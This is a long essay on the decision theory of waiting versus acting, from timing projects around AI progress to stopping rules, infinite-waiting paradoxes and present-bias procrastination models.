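In One Useful Thing's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, the business professor Ethan Mollick applies the idea to novels, software and academic papers. He had helped develop a game that guided teams through innovation. When GPT-4 appeared, he gave it similar steps to follow, got a few dozen ideas in a couple of minutes, and concluded that he could have waited. Mollick suggests that before starting a long project, people should ask how much AI will improve before they finish, and whether the improvement would save them more time than they would spend waiting for it.

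Whether to wait depends on how quickly AI is speeding up the work in question. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a small direct test of this in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It gave participants eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

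If new tools brought a speed-up of this size every year, only projects longer than 20 months would finish sooner by waiting. If they did so every six months, the threshold would be 10 months. But this was a pilot with one task, and other kinds of work may speed up much less or much more.

Many AI benchmarks have improved faster than this, but they usually don't measure speed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, such as half of the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. *METR Time Horizons* put the growth of these horizons in early 2026 at about ten times a year.

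Suppose someone mistakes this for a tenfold yearly speed-up and uses it to plan a 12-month project. By the formula, they should wait a little over four months and can expect to finish before month 10. If the real speed-up is 1.8-fold a year, they will finish at month 14, two months later than if they had started at once.

Time horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. METR (2026) found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks. According to *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), a more basic problem is that a point on a benchmark doesn't stand for a fixed amount of ability, so a small rise in a score may make a tool far more useful or hardly more useful at all.

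Even direct measurements of speed are difficult. METR (2026) reported in February that AI tools from early 2025 had made experienced software developers take 19% longer. In a later experiment, returning developers saved an estimated 18% of their time and new recruits saved an estimated 4%, but the uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no saving. The true savings were probably larger, because many developers kept tasks out of the study that they no longer wanted to do without AI.

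Progress may also be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was accelerating AI research at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times. If users' work also began to speed up twice as fast, the threshold for waiting would halve. However, much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it can't be used to predict how much time next year's model will save a novelist.

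Uncertainty about the rate matters less if a project can adopt new tools along the way, as one of Mollick's readers pointed out in reply to the starship comparison. A team that has already started can switch to a new model when it comes out and keep its data, tests and understanding of the problem. Mollick acknowledges that he could get AI to build teaching games only because he had spent years building them himself.

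Suppose a project takes ten months by hand, and an AI system that could finish it in a few days may come out in six months. If the system arrives on time, a team that starts now and one that waits both finish at about month six. If it doesn't, the first team finishes at month ten and the second at month sixteen. Starting now risks six months of unnecessary work, so waiting makes sense mainly when the work is expensive and the finishing date doesn't matter much.

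### Improving first and producing later

An agent can also wait while it improves itself, for example by studying. Suppose its ability starts at 1 and grows at a rate g as long as it does nothing but study. When it switches to production, its ability stops growing, and its yearly output equals its ability. If it has T years in total and switches after s years, it produces

e^(gs) × (T − s)

The formula is the same as for training runs, so the agent should switch from studying to producing 1/g before the end, where g is the growth rate. With 40 years and a growth rate of 0.1 per year, it should study for 30 years and produce for 10. Its total output is 201, compared with 40 if it produces from the start. At this growth rate, an agent with less than ten years in total shouldn't study at all.

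Without an end date, the result depends on the discount rate r. An output of 1 per year forever is worth 1/r today, so switching after s years is worth

e^((g − r)s)/r

With g = 0.1 and r = 0.05, switching at once is worth 20, switching after 10 years is worth 33, and switching after 50 years is worth 244. An agent that follows the two-rates rule therefore never switches, so it produces nothing.

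Few people would study for 30 years of a 40-year career. One reason is that the same amount of study usually adds less, in percentage terms, to an ability that is already high. Suppose each year of study adds 0.1 to the agent's ability instead of 10%. After t years the ability is 1 + 0.1t, and its growth rate has fallen to

0.1/(1 + 0.1t)

This equals a discount rate of 0.05 after ten years. Even without an end date, the agent should then stop studying and start producing, at twice its original ability. This plan is worth 24 today, compared with 20 for starting at once. If the agent instead has 40 years and doesn't discount, it should study for 15 years and produce for 25.

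Diminishing returns end the wait only if they bring the growth rate below the discount rate. An agent with a discount rate of 5% would still study forever if its growth slowed from 10% a year towards 6%.

Learning by doing is the other common reason to start early. If ability grows only through doing the work, the agent gains nothing by waiting. An engineer may have to build a slow engine to find out how to build a fast one. The programmer who ran the year-long calculation in 1982 said he wouldn't have learned anything at the time without writing and testing the code.

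Most skills improve through both study and work. The next table is for the same agent as before, with 40 years, no discounting and ability that grows at a rate of 0.1 per year during study, except that ability now also grows during work.

| Growth rate during work | Years of study | Years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 26 | 14 |
| 0.09 | 14 | 26 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 40 |

The agent should start work early only if it learns almost as much from working as from studying. Without an end date, learning a little on the job gives it no reason to start sooner. For example, at a discount rate of 0.05, an agent whose ability grows at 0.1 during study and 0.03 during work does better the longer it studies, so it never starts work.

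### When to stop planning

Someone with the right tools and enough skill may still gain by thinking longer about what to do. But thinking takes time, and the statistician I. J. Good argued around 1970 that a rational agent should take that time into account. In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea for programs such as chess engines, which have to decide when to stop searching and make a move.

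The *value of computation* is how much the agent expects a further step of thinking to improve its choice, minus the loss from the time it takes. The stopping rule is to keep thinking as long as some further step has a positive value, and then take the action that looks best.

Suppose a carpenter can build a staircase in two ways. Method A will earn 100 dollars. Method B will earn either 140 or 40, with equal probability, and an hour of measuring and calculating would show which. If the carpenter has to choose now, A is better, because B earns only 90 on average. After an hour of planning, the carpenter would choose B if it will earn 140 and A otherwise, and so earn 120 on average. The planning is worth doing if the hour costs less than 20 dollars.

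This gain is a kind of option value in which the information comes from the agent's own thinking. It depends entirely on the chance that the agent will change its mind. If method B could earn at most 95 dollars, calculating the exact figure would have no value, however uncertain the carpenter was about the amount.

Russell and Wefald's programs estimated the value of one computation at a time, as if the agent would act immediately afterwards. This is quick, but it can make the agent stop computing too early, because it sometimes takes several computations to change a decision.

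Suppose method B earns 80 dollars on average, but two unknown factors are each equally likely to add or subtract 20 dollars. Checking either one costs 1 dollar. After one good result, the carpenter would expect B to earn 100 dollars, no better than A. A single check therefore can't improve the choice, so a short-sighted carpenter stops without checking either factor.

A carpenter who looks two steps ahead makes the first check and continues only if the result is good. The first result is good half of the time, and the second check then has a 50% chance of showing that B earns 120 dollars. The plan therefore has a 25% chance of gaining 20 dollars, which is worth 5 dollars on average. The checks cost an average of 1.50 dollars, since the carpenter makes the second one only half of the time, so the average net gain is 3.50 dollars.

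Looking further ahead would avoid the mistake, but the number of possible sequences of computations grows very quickly. Working out exactly how long to think could take longer than solving the original problem, so an agent needs a rough rule, such as considering a few promising sequences or setting a time limit in advance.

Planning can also go on for too long. Suppose the first hour of planning adds 80 dollars to a plan's value, and each later hour adds half as much as the one before. If an hour costs 15 dollars, the agent should stop after three hours. If the agent treats its time as free, it never acts, because every further hour still improves the plan, even though all the improvements after the tenth hour add up to less than 16 cents.

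People make both mistakes, as the experiment by Descamps, Massoni and Page showed.

### Leaving the work to someone else

An agent may also defer because someone more capable can do the job later. Suppose a job is worth 100 dollars and allows only one attempt. The agent has a 60% chance of success, and its successor will have a 90% chance next year. With a discount factor of 0.95, the agent's attempt is worth 60 dollars now and the successor's is worth 85.50. The agent should defer if its successor is more than about 70% likely to make the attempt.

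The successor may have the same reason to defer to an even better one. In this example the deferral has to end, because no successor can succeed more than 100% of the time. An agent with a 96% chance of success should act now, since even certain success next year would be worth only 95 dollars. If the value of the job could keep growing, there would be no such limit, and agents might keep deferring forever. In that case, even an agent that can prove its successors will choose well needs a separate reason to believe that one of them will act.

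Agents that share a job can also leave it to each other. *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate* (Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith, 2025) studies this in *labour games*, where a group has to complete U units of work within T time steps. In each step, every agent either works, at a cost to itself, or does nothing. If the group doesn't finish in time, each agent incurs a penalty. An agent's capacity is the penalty divided by its cost per unit of work, so an agent with a capacity of 15 would do up to 15 units rather than let the group miss the deadline.

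Suppose two cleaning robots, each with a capacity of 15, have 20 hours to clean ten rooms. A robot can clean one room per hour. Schiavone and colleagues show that the robots should behave as follows:

1. Both do nothing for ten hours, because the other might do some of the work.
2. With ten hours left, a robot working alone would have to start now. Both clean a room, and each learns that the other is willing to work.
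3. Eight rooms remain, which two robots can clean in four hours, so both stop again.
4. With four hours left, they start cleaning and finish at the last moment.

Three robots with a capacity of 6 each could easily share the ten rooms, but none would clean all ten alone. So none would risk starting first, and the rooms would stay dirty.

Without a hard deadline, even the capable robots never start, because the game penalizes them for a dirty room only when time runs out. If each robot were instead penalized for every hour that the rooms stayed dirty, a robot that expected no help would start at once.

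Schiavone and colleagues also trained groups of four AI agents to play the game. Only two agents in each group had enough capacity to do the whole job alone. The groups quickly learned to finish at the last moment, with the two more capable agents each doing about half the work and the others doing very little. The agents were simple programs that learned from rewards in a single game, so the experiment is better evidence about the incentives than about the AI agents that companies use.

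When Schiavone and colleagues cut the cost of each agent's first unit of work by 90%, the less capable agents contributed more, even though later units cost the same as before. Starting had become an easy way for an agent to show the others that it was willing to work. Letting the agents see each other's capacities had a similar effect.

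## When every later moment is better

Schiavone and colleagues' cleaning robots had a deadline, so there was a latest time they could start. Suppose instead that an agent has no deadline, doesn't discount, loses nothing by waiting and knows what it would get on every date. If the reward keeps growing, this agent has no best time to act.

The philosopher John Pollock described the simplest case in 1983. In Futility Closet's version, *Alcohol Problem*, a bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever, whereas an ordinary fine wine eventually goes bad. EverBetter Wine would always be better a year later, so an owner who always waits for it to improve never drinks it.

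The puzzle arises only if the owner is immortal and has a single bottle. A mortal owner could drink it on what they expect to be their last good evening. The owner must also be perfectly patient, because the two-rates rule gives a stopping date unless the wine's growth rate stays above the discount rate forever.

### Bargains in the afterlife

The wine's owner loses nothing by waiting, but waiting longer can always seem worthwhile even when it hurts. Edward Gracely published an example in 1988, which Futility Closet's *The Devil's Game* (2012) retells. Ms. C is in hell, and the devil lets her play one game of chance for her freedom. Her chance of winning is 1/2 if she plays today, 2/3 if she plays tomorrow, 3/4 the day after, and so on. If she wins, she goes to heaven. If she loses, she stays in hell forever.

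After a year, her chance is about 0.997268, and another day would add only 0.000007. But endless joy is at stake, so even this tiny improvement seems worth more than a day of torment. The same is true on every later day. Gracely points out that waiting forever would defeat its own purpose, since Ms. C would stay in hell to improve her chances of leaving it.

The argument depends on the prize being infinite. Suppose winning is worth only a million times as much to Ms. C as avoiding one day in hell. On day n, waiting another day raises her chance of winning by 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), so it is worthwhile as long as

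1,000,000/((n + 1)(n + 2)) > 1

This stops being true on day 999. She should play then, with a 99.9% chance of winning.

*Gambling with the devil* (Bertram, 2003) describes a version in which the devil tosses a coin once on the first day, twice on the second, and so on, and a single head frees the prisoner. The chance of escape approaches certainty much faster, so with the same finite prize the prisoner should play on day 19. Readers who said when they would play themselves gave answers from the first day to the thirtieth.

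An infinite prize also spoils the usual calculation of expected value. Half of an infinite value is still infinite, so playing today has the same expected value as playing in a year. To conclude that playing later is better, Ms. C has to compare her chances of winning without multiplying them by the prize.

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a puzzle called *Trumped*, which involves no chance. Donald is in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends one day in Hell, after which he will return to Purgatory forever. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so Donald accepts. As he leaves Hell the next evening, God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell. He accepts, and he accepts the same offer every day after that. If he stopped after 100 days in Hell, he would get 200 days in Heaven.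 But he never stops, so he spends eternity in Hell, which is far worse than staying in Purgatory.

### The lazy immortal

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter gives an example with exact numbers in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*. An agent lives through cycles numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In each cycle it can wait, which pays nothing, or act. The first time it acts, in cycle k, it receives a single reward of

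(k − 1)/k

The reward is 0 in the first cycle, 1/2 in the second and 2/3 in the third. An agent that knows how long it will live and wants the largest total reward should act in its last cycle.

| Lifetime in cycles | Best cycle to act | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.999 |

Every agent that will live longer than 50 cycles waits in cycle 50, and the same reasoning applies to any other cycle. So as the lifetime grows without limit, the best plans get closer to a plan that waits in every cycle. That plan earns nothing, although an immortal agent could earn 0.99 by acting in cycle 100, and could get as close to 1 as it liked by acting later. Hutter summarizes this as "immortal agents are lazy".

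In this example, solving the problem for longer and longer lifetimes fails as a way to find the right plan for an immortal agent. As the lifetime grows, the rewards of the best plans approach 1, but the plans themselves approach a plan with a reward of 0.

### A limit that no plan reaches

The rewards available to Hutter's agent are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. All of them are below 1, but for any number below 1, the agent can get a larger reward by waiting long enough. This makes 1 the *least upper bound* of the rewards, but not their maximum. An agent with finitely many options always has at least one best option, because a finite set of rewards always has a maximum, but an agent with infinitely many options may have none.

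Some of the puzzles have no upper bound. In the next table, a bottle of EverBetter Wine gains one unit of quality every year.

| Case | Result of stopping on date n | Least upper bound | Result of never stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutter's agent | (n − 1)/n | 1 | 0 |
| Ms. C's chance of escape | n/(n + 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Wine that gains one unit a year | n | none | 0 |
| Donald's days in Heaven minus days in Hell | n | none | endless Hell |

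The section on uncertainty described a firm with no cost of delay, which had the same difficulty. The later it planned to invest, the closer its plan's value came to 1,000 dollars, but no date gave the full 1,000.

In all these cases, the result improves at every step and then collapses if the steps never end. Arntzenius and colleagues give another example, this time with money. At 12:00, a bank gives Donald ten numbered roubles on condition that he burns the lowest-numbered rouble he has. It repeats the offer at 12:30, at 12:45, and so on, making infinitely many offers before 1:00. Each offer leaves Donald nine roubles richer. But at 1:00 he has no money, because he has burned every rouble by then: rouble 1 at 12:00, rouble 2 at 12:30, and so on. Adding up his gains gives the right total after any finite number of offers, but not after all of them.

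### Keeping a reward in reach without collecting it

An agent can go wrong here by taking less than it could have had, or by keeping a reward within reach forever without collecting it. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage distinguished these two failures in their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*.

Let V* be the least upper bound on what the agent can still expect to get from its present situation. An action *conserves* value if

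reward from the action + average V* afterwards = V* before

A plan is *thrifty* if all its actions conserve value. The course notes *Thirfty and equalizing policies* (2023) describe such a plan as one that makes no "immediate, irremediable mistakes". A plan is *equalizing* if the average V* still in reach shrinks to zero as time passes, so in the long run the agent leaves no value uncollected.

A plan is optimal if and only if it is both thrifty and equalizing. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) proves this for a problem without discounting, in which a controller tries to reach a target before a disaster happens. For example, an aircraft has to reach its destination without a collision. According to *Two Characterizations of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (Karatzas and Sudderth, 2010), the result "holds in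 great generality".

To test the wine against both conditions, suppose its quality in year k is (k − 1)/k, the same as the reward in Hutter's example. As long as the bottle is full, V* is 1. Waiting gives no reward but leaves V* at 1, so it conserves value. Drinking the wine in year 10 gives a reward of 0.9 and leaves nothing for later, so it loses 0.1, and drinking it in any other year loses something too. The only thrifty plan is therefore never to drink it. But this plan isn't equalizing, because V* stays at 1 forever.

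Any plan's shortfall from V* is the sum of what its actions lose and what it never collects.

| Plan | Thrifty? | Equalizing? | Lost by acting | Never collected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink in year 10 | No | Yes | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Drink in year 100 | No | Yes | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Never drink | Yes | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No plan passes both tests, so none is optimal. An owner who checks only whether each step preserves their prospects will never drink the wine, yet won't find any step that was a mistake.

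The equalizing condition is easy to overlook because many ordinary problems satisfy it automatically. If the agent's life ends on a known date, the agent can gain nothing after that date, so every plan is equalizing and the agent only has to be thrifty. *Martingale approach to stochastic differential games of control and stopping* (2008) treats a game in which every strategy also satisfies this condition, so thriftiness is enough there too. Checking one step at a time works well in such problems, but it fails when the agent can wait forever.

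### The argument for always waiting

The reasoning that keeps the wine in its bottle has five steps:

1. Whatever the year, drinking the wine next year is better than drinking it this year.
2. An owner who waits this year can still drink the wine next year.
3. So waiting this year is better than drinking this year.
4. Each year, the owner should do whichever is better.
5. So the owner should wait every year.

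Steps 1 and 2 are true in Pollock's story, but step 3 doesn't follow from them. Step 1 compares two complete plans, both ending with the owner drinking the wine. Waiting this year is only the first part of a plan, so its value depends on what the owner does afterwards. In year 10, drinking at once gives a quality of 0.9. Waiting a year and then drinking gives 0.909, but waiting forever gives 0.

The conclusion also undermines the argument for it. Waiting this year is better only if the owner will drink the wine later. An owner who accepts step 5 will never drink it, so for that owner step 3 is false.

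Arntzenius and colleagues find the same mistake in Donald's reasoning. He judges each offer separately, without considering which later offers he will accept. A day in Hell for two days in Heaven is a good bargain if he eventually stops accepting, but he never reaches Heaven if he accepts every offer. They add that the story leaves out facts Donald would need, such as whether God will make him another offer if he refuses one.

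A more careful version of the argument compares complete plans from the start. For every plan to drink the wine in some year, there is a better plan to drink it later, so none of these plans is the best. This doesn't make the only remaining plan, never drinking, the best, because it is worse than drinking in any year after the first. Ruling out every other option identifies the best one when the list is finite. If three of four restaurants are each worse than some other restaurant on the list, the fourth must be the best. But with infinitely many plans, every plan can be worse than another one.

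*The Number Choosing Game*, an online essay, imagines a player who names any finite number and, after finishing it, receives that much *utility*, a measure of how much an agent values an outcome. One reader argued that the rational player never stops speaking, because at any moment they can expect a larger reward by continuing. The reader added that if time never ends, it doesn't matter that the player never receives anything. But a player who will never finish has no reason to expect a larger reward.

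### Denying that the case is possible

If waiting forever is a mistake, the agent still needs to know when to stop. Many people would rather reject the question because nobody lives forever or owns a wine that always improves.

One way to do this is to limit utility so that nothing can be infinitely good or bad. Ms. C then has a best day to play, as in the million-to-one calculation. One of Bertram's readers suggested that hell might hurt less each day as people got used to it, which would make an eternity there only finitely bad. In the coin-tossing version, the prisoner should play at once if each day is half as bad as the one before, and on the thirteenth day if the suffering fades by only 0.01% a day.

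A limit on utility can also stop an agent from gambling forever. In another game from *The Number Choosing Game*, a player starts with 100 units of utility and can toss a coin as often as they like. Each head triples their total, and a tail reduces it to zero. The average result of ten tosses is about 5,767 units, but the player has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of keeping anything. Another toss always raises the average, so a player who cares only about the average never stops and is practically certain to lose everything. If no outcome could be worth more than 1,000 units, the player should stop after two heads, with 900.

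But limiting utility doesn't help the owner of the wine whose quality is (k − 1)/k. That quality never exceeds 1, but it keeps rising, so there is still no best year to drink the wine. A limit works for Ms. C because she loses something with each day of waiting, while the possible gain from another day shrinks towards zero. The wine's owner loses nothing by waiting, so even the smallest gain is a reason to wait.

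Kieran Healy, commenting on Bertram's puzzle, objected that a limit on utility is arbitrary unless there is some reason for it besides avoiding the puzzle. Arntzenius and colleagues call such restrictions a "craven line of retreat" and would accept them only as a last resort. Their example of a reasonable person with unlimited utility is Methuselah, who would give up a guaranteed dollar for any chance, however small, of a long enough extension to his life. Suppose instead that extra life, however long, could never be worth more than a million dollars to him. A one-in-ten-million chance of it would then be worth at most ten cents, so he would have to take the dollar over that chance of living for a trillion years. Preferring the chance may be unusual, but it doesn't seem incoherent.

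Another way to rule out this case is to assume that the agent has a finite lifetime. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives his model of an ideal agent a large but finite number of cycles, mainly because the total reward may have no limit as the lifetime goes to infinity. This guarantees a best plan if the agent also has finitely many possible actions and observations. The best plan can still be strange. In the earlier example, an agent with a million cycles could collect 0.999 in cycle 1,000, but the best plan is to wait another 999,000 cycles for less than 0.001 more. The agent also has to know when its life will end, and often nobody knows this in advance.

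*Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options* makes a more modest denial about the agent's own thinking. It points out that a real agent can consider only finitely many decisions in an hour, and that the agent can also consider how it is likely to behave. In a case like Donald's, an agent that knows it will keep accepting offers should refuse the first one, while an agent with perfect self-discipline can choose a number of days and stick to it.

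This is sensible advice for real agents, who can choose the best of the plans they think of. But the owner of the wine could think of a later year with almost no extra effort, so the answer depends on when they happen to stop thinking. The advice also leaves the original question about an ideal agent unanswered. *The Number Choosing Game* claims that logic alone doesn't guarantee a perfectly rational choice. Because this isn't a claim about the real world, it can't be refuted by pointing out that such a game is impossible in practice.

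### Choosing a good enough time

*Satisficing* means choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. The wine's owner could decide how much quality they are willing to give up. Drinking in year k falls short of the upper bound by 1/k, so if they accept a loss of 0.01, any year from the hundredth onwards will do. Arntzenius and colleagues similarly suggest picking a very large number when utility has an upper bound, because this brings the agent very close to that bound.

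Dubins and Savage dealt only with optimal plans. Sudderth (1972), in *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies*, extended their work to plans that fall short of the upper bound by no more than a chosen amount. *Positive Dynamic Programming* (2024) discusses a related theorem by Donald Ornstein, which applies to problems whose possible situations can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the upper bounds are finite, the agent can get at least 99% of V*, or any other percentage below 100, with a rule that depends only on its present situation. For the wine, one such rule is "Drink it if it is at least 100 years old," which the owner can follow just by reading the label.

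The main objection is that the owner has no special reason to stop in year 100. Waiting one more year would add 0.0001 units of quality and lose nothing, so refusing to wait looks like a mistake, even though the gain is tiny. A defender can answer that following the rule yields 0.99, while an owner who always waits for the next improvement never drinks and gets nothing. This is a good reason to adopt the rule, but a weaker reason to obey it in year 100, when the owner could switch to a rule to drink in year 101. Some agents may therefore need a way to bind themselves to their choice.

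Satisficing also loses its main advantage if the wine gains one unit of quality every year, because there is no upper bound to get close to. Drinking in year 1,000 gives 1,000 units, but waiting another thousand years would double that. The owner has to make up any standard for a good enough wine.

Choosing the year at random doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the owner drinks the wine in year 2 with probability 1/2, in year 4 with probability 1/4, in year 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible year adds 1 to the average quality (2 × 1/2, 4 × 1/4, 8 × 1/8, and so on), so the average is infinite, even though the owner is certain to drink the wine eventually. But half of the time they drink it in year 2, when it is worth only two units. They could also double every date in the lottery and get a wine twice as good whatever the draw.

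### Ranking the options, or accepting a dilemma

When there is no upper bound, Arntzenius and colleagues recommend ranking the choices without asking which one is rational. In their example, God lets a person choose any finite lifespan, and the person values every extra year equally. Asking for two years is better than asking for one, and asking for three is better still, but there is no further fact about which number the person should choose.

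This view doesn't need an arbitrary threshold, and it still rules out never drinking the wine. But a person who has the complete ranking still doesn't know what number to say. Arntzenius and colleagues reply that this difficulty isn't new. In the old philosophical example of Buridan's ass, a donkey stands between two equally attractive bales of hay. A real donkey would eat one rather than starve, without needing a reason to prefer it. But the donkey loses nothing by picking either bale, whereas a person choosing a lifespan could always have picked a better one.

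*The Number Choosing Game* concludes from this that no player can be perfectly rational. A player who says 2 is more rational than one who says 1, and so on without end. The same is true if the number has to be below 100, since 99.9 is better than 99, and 99.99 is better still. A rational agent is commonly defined as one who always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, and in this game there is no such action.

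One reader thought this result was less surprising than it sounded. Some problems in *linear programming*, a standard method for finding the largest value of a quantity under given constraints, have no largest value, and the right response is to report this and move on. The essay's author replied that the player can report it too, but must still name a number.

Another reader blamed the definition, arguing that it is contradictory to ask for a utility maximizer where there is no maximum. This is a serious objection to calling the player irrational. People usually criticize a choice because the person could have avoided the mistake, but any number a player names is smaller than some other number. Under the ranking view, we can call 3 a poor choice and a billion a better one without blaming the player for missing a maximum that doesn't exist. A player who never finishes naming a number deserves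 more criticism, because naming any positive number would have been better.

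## Plans renewed every day and never carried out

The owner of the wine that improves forever has no best year to drink it, but people also put things off endlessly when there is a good time to act. Someone who needs a dental check-up may agree that this week would be far better than next year, plan to book it tomorrow, and make the same plan the next day.

Economists often explain this with *present bias*, the tendency to give extra weight to costs and rewards that come today. Going to the dentist today seems much worse than going tomorrow, but going on Thursday doesn't seem much worse than going on Friday until Thursday comes.

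### The beta-delta model

The usual model of present bias adds one number to exponential discounting. If u₀ is how good or bad today is for the agent, u₁ is the same for tomorrow, and so on, the agent values a plan at

u₀ + β × (δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here δ is the ordinary discount factor, not the cost of delay. The number β measures present bias. When β = 1, the agent has no present bias and discounts exponentially. If β is 0.9 and δ is almost 1, a cost of 100 counts as 100 if it falls today and as about 90 if it falls on any later day.

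Whether such an agent ever acts depends on how it expects to behave later. A *naive* agent believes its present bias will be gone tomorrow, while a *sophisticated* agent knows it will be just as biased tomorrow.

Suppose a task costs c on the day the agent does it and brings a benefit of v every day from the next day on. Waiting one day moves the cost from today, when it has full weight, to tomorrow, when it has a weight of β. In the agent's eyes, this saves (1 − β) × c. The agent also loses one day's benefit, which counts as β × v. With almost no long-run discounting, it prefers tomorrow to today if

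(1 − β) × c > β × v

A naive agent is sure that it will do the task tomorrow, so it only compares doing it today with doing it tomorrow. If it prefers tomorrow, it makes the same comparison and the same choice the next day, and never does the task. The total benefit doesn't affect the choice, because each decision is only about one more day's delay. The agent would put off even a task whose benefits would last a thousand years.

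With β = 0.9, a task that costs 100 and brings 10 a day meets the condition. Waiting a day appears to save 10 in cost and lose 9 in benefits, so it looks better by 1. After ten days of waiting, the agent has lost 100 in benefits, as much as the task costs.

A sophisticated agent can't fool itself this way. Waiting two days would still save only 10 but lose 18, so the agent accepts a delay of one day but not two. It waits if it expects to do the task tomorrow, and acts today if it expects to put the task off again. Either way, it finishes within two days.

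Even slight naivety can make the delay endless. Suppose the agent's β is 0.90, but it believes β will be 0.91 from tomorrow on. It then expects to do the task tomorrow, because it will weigh a saving of 9 from waiting against a loss of 9.1. So it is willing to wait one day, and it is just as willing every day after that.

A mistaken forecast can have this effect even if the agent's preferences are time-consistent. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) models agents whose impatience varies at random. If such an agent is certain it will be patient from tomorrow on, it behaves exactly like a naive agent with present bias.

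### A good task and a better one

People with several possible tasks may put off all of them because they keep planning to do the best one later. O'Donoghue and Rabin studied agents who can choose one task from a list and do it once in *Choice and Procrastination* (2000). The next table applies their model to two tasks, with β = 0.9 and almost no long-run discounting.

| Task | Cost | Benefit per day | Saved by waiting a day | Lost by waiting a day |
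|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Better | 100 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If only the good task is available, a naive agent does it immediately. If the better task is also available, the agent prefers that one, because the extra benefit of 8 a day makes up for the extra cost in less than two weeks. But every day the agent plans to do the better task tomorrow, so after a year it has gained nothing. It would have gained about 720 from the good task, or about 3,550 from the better one.

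The agent could still do the good task at any time, on the same terms as before. It doesn't, because it compares the good task with doing the better one tomorrow, when the real alternative is doing nothing. Unlike the shoppers who couldn't decide between two CD players, this agent can easily decide which option is best.

O'Donoghue and Rabin explain that the agent picks the task with the largest long-run benefit, but decides when to do it mostly by comparing the effort it takes with the benefit it brings in a single day. They prove that an extra option can never make a sophisticated agent procrastinate in this way, but that for an agent with any degree of naivety, there is always some extra task that would.

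The result depends on the agent being able to do only one of the tasks. If it could do both and the benefits added up, it would do the good task today. But if the good task is a stopgap, such as patching a roof that the agent means to replace, the agent expects to need the patch for only one day. That isn't worth a cost of 10, so the roof keeps leaking.

In one of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a person saving for retirement has 10,000 dollars in an account that pays 1% interest and could easily move it to one that pays 6%. After 30 years, the money would grow to about 13,500 dollars at 1% and 57,400 at 6%. With some searching, the person might find an account that pays 6.2%, which would bring the total to about 60,800. They plan to search soon, and meanwhile leave the money at 1%. Each day of delay loses only about 1.40 dollars in interest, so there never seems to be any hurry. If they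 had only 1,000 dollars to invest, they might decide the search wasn't worthwhile and move the money to the 6% account right away.

Higher stakes can therefore increase procrastination. In another of their examples, β is 0.6, one task costs nothing, and the other costs 40.

| Discount factor per period | Benefit of the free task | Benefit of the costly task | What a naive agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
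| 0.8 | 11 | 20 | The free task, at once |
| 0.8 | 22 | 40 | Nothing |
| 0.8 | 44 | 80 | The costly task, at once |
| 0.9 | 11 | 20 | Nothing |

Doubling both benefits stops the agent from doing the effortless task, because it now plans to do the one that takes effort. Doubling them again makes the loss from each period of delay large enough that the agent acts. In the last row, the agent procrastinates because it cares more about the long run, which leads it to make a more ambitious plan that it doesn't carry out.

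A naive agent may start a project with several steps and then give up. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) uses a model of this by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren. Suppose a project has a reward of 100 and two steps, which take 4 and 92 units of effort. With β = 0.9, the total effort seems to be 4 + 0.9 × 92 = 86.8 at the start, and the reward counts as 90, so the agent takes the first step. The second step then takes the full 92, which is more than 90, so the agent abandons the project.

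### Why the agent doesn't learn

Someone who has planned every day for a year to move their savings should eventually notice that the plan isn't working. O'Donoghue and Rabin accept this and regard endless delay as a product of their simple model. In real life, a deadline may force people to act, or they may realize that they will never do the task tomorrow and so do it today. But O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that people learn this slowly, and that someone who has learned it about tax returns may not apply it to their savings.

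*Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control* (Christensen and Murooka, 2019) suggests that people may also put off learning how biased they are. In its model, an agent has to spend a period thinking about its past behavior to find this out, and it may postpone doing so as it does the task. If the agent discounts hyperbolically, so that a reward's value falls steeply at first and then more slowly with delay, this can happen even when the time spent is the only drawback of learning. In the beta-delta model, it can happen only if learning has some further drawback.

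One of their examples is a person choosing between a university degree and an apprenticeship. Because of their present bias, this person would do best to start the apprenticeship now. But they expect to be more disciplined next year, so they plan to go to university then. A year later they make the same plan, and they may never finish either.

### Artificial agents that postpone

A computer program can do this too, without any feelings about work. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts only the rewards of the present step and the next one. It can collect a single reward at any step, worth 1/2 in the first step, 2/3 in the second, 3/4 in the third, and so on.

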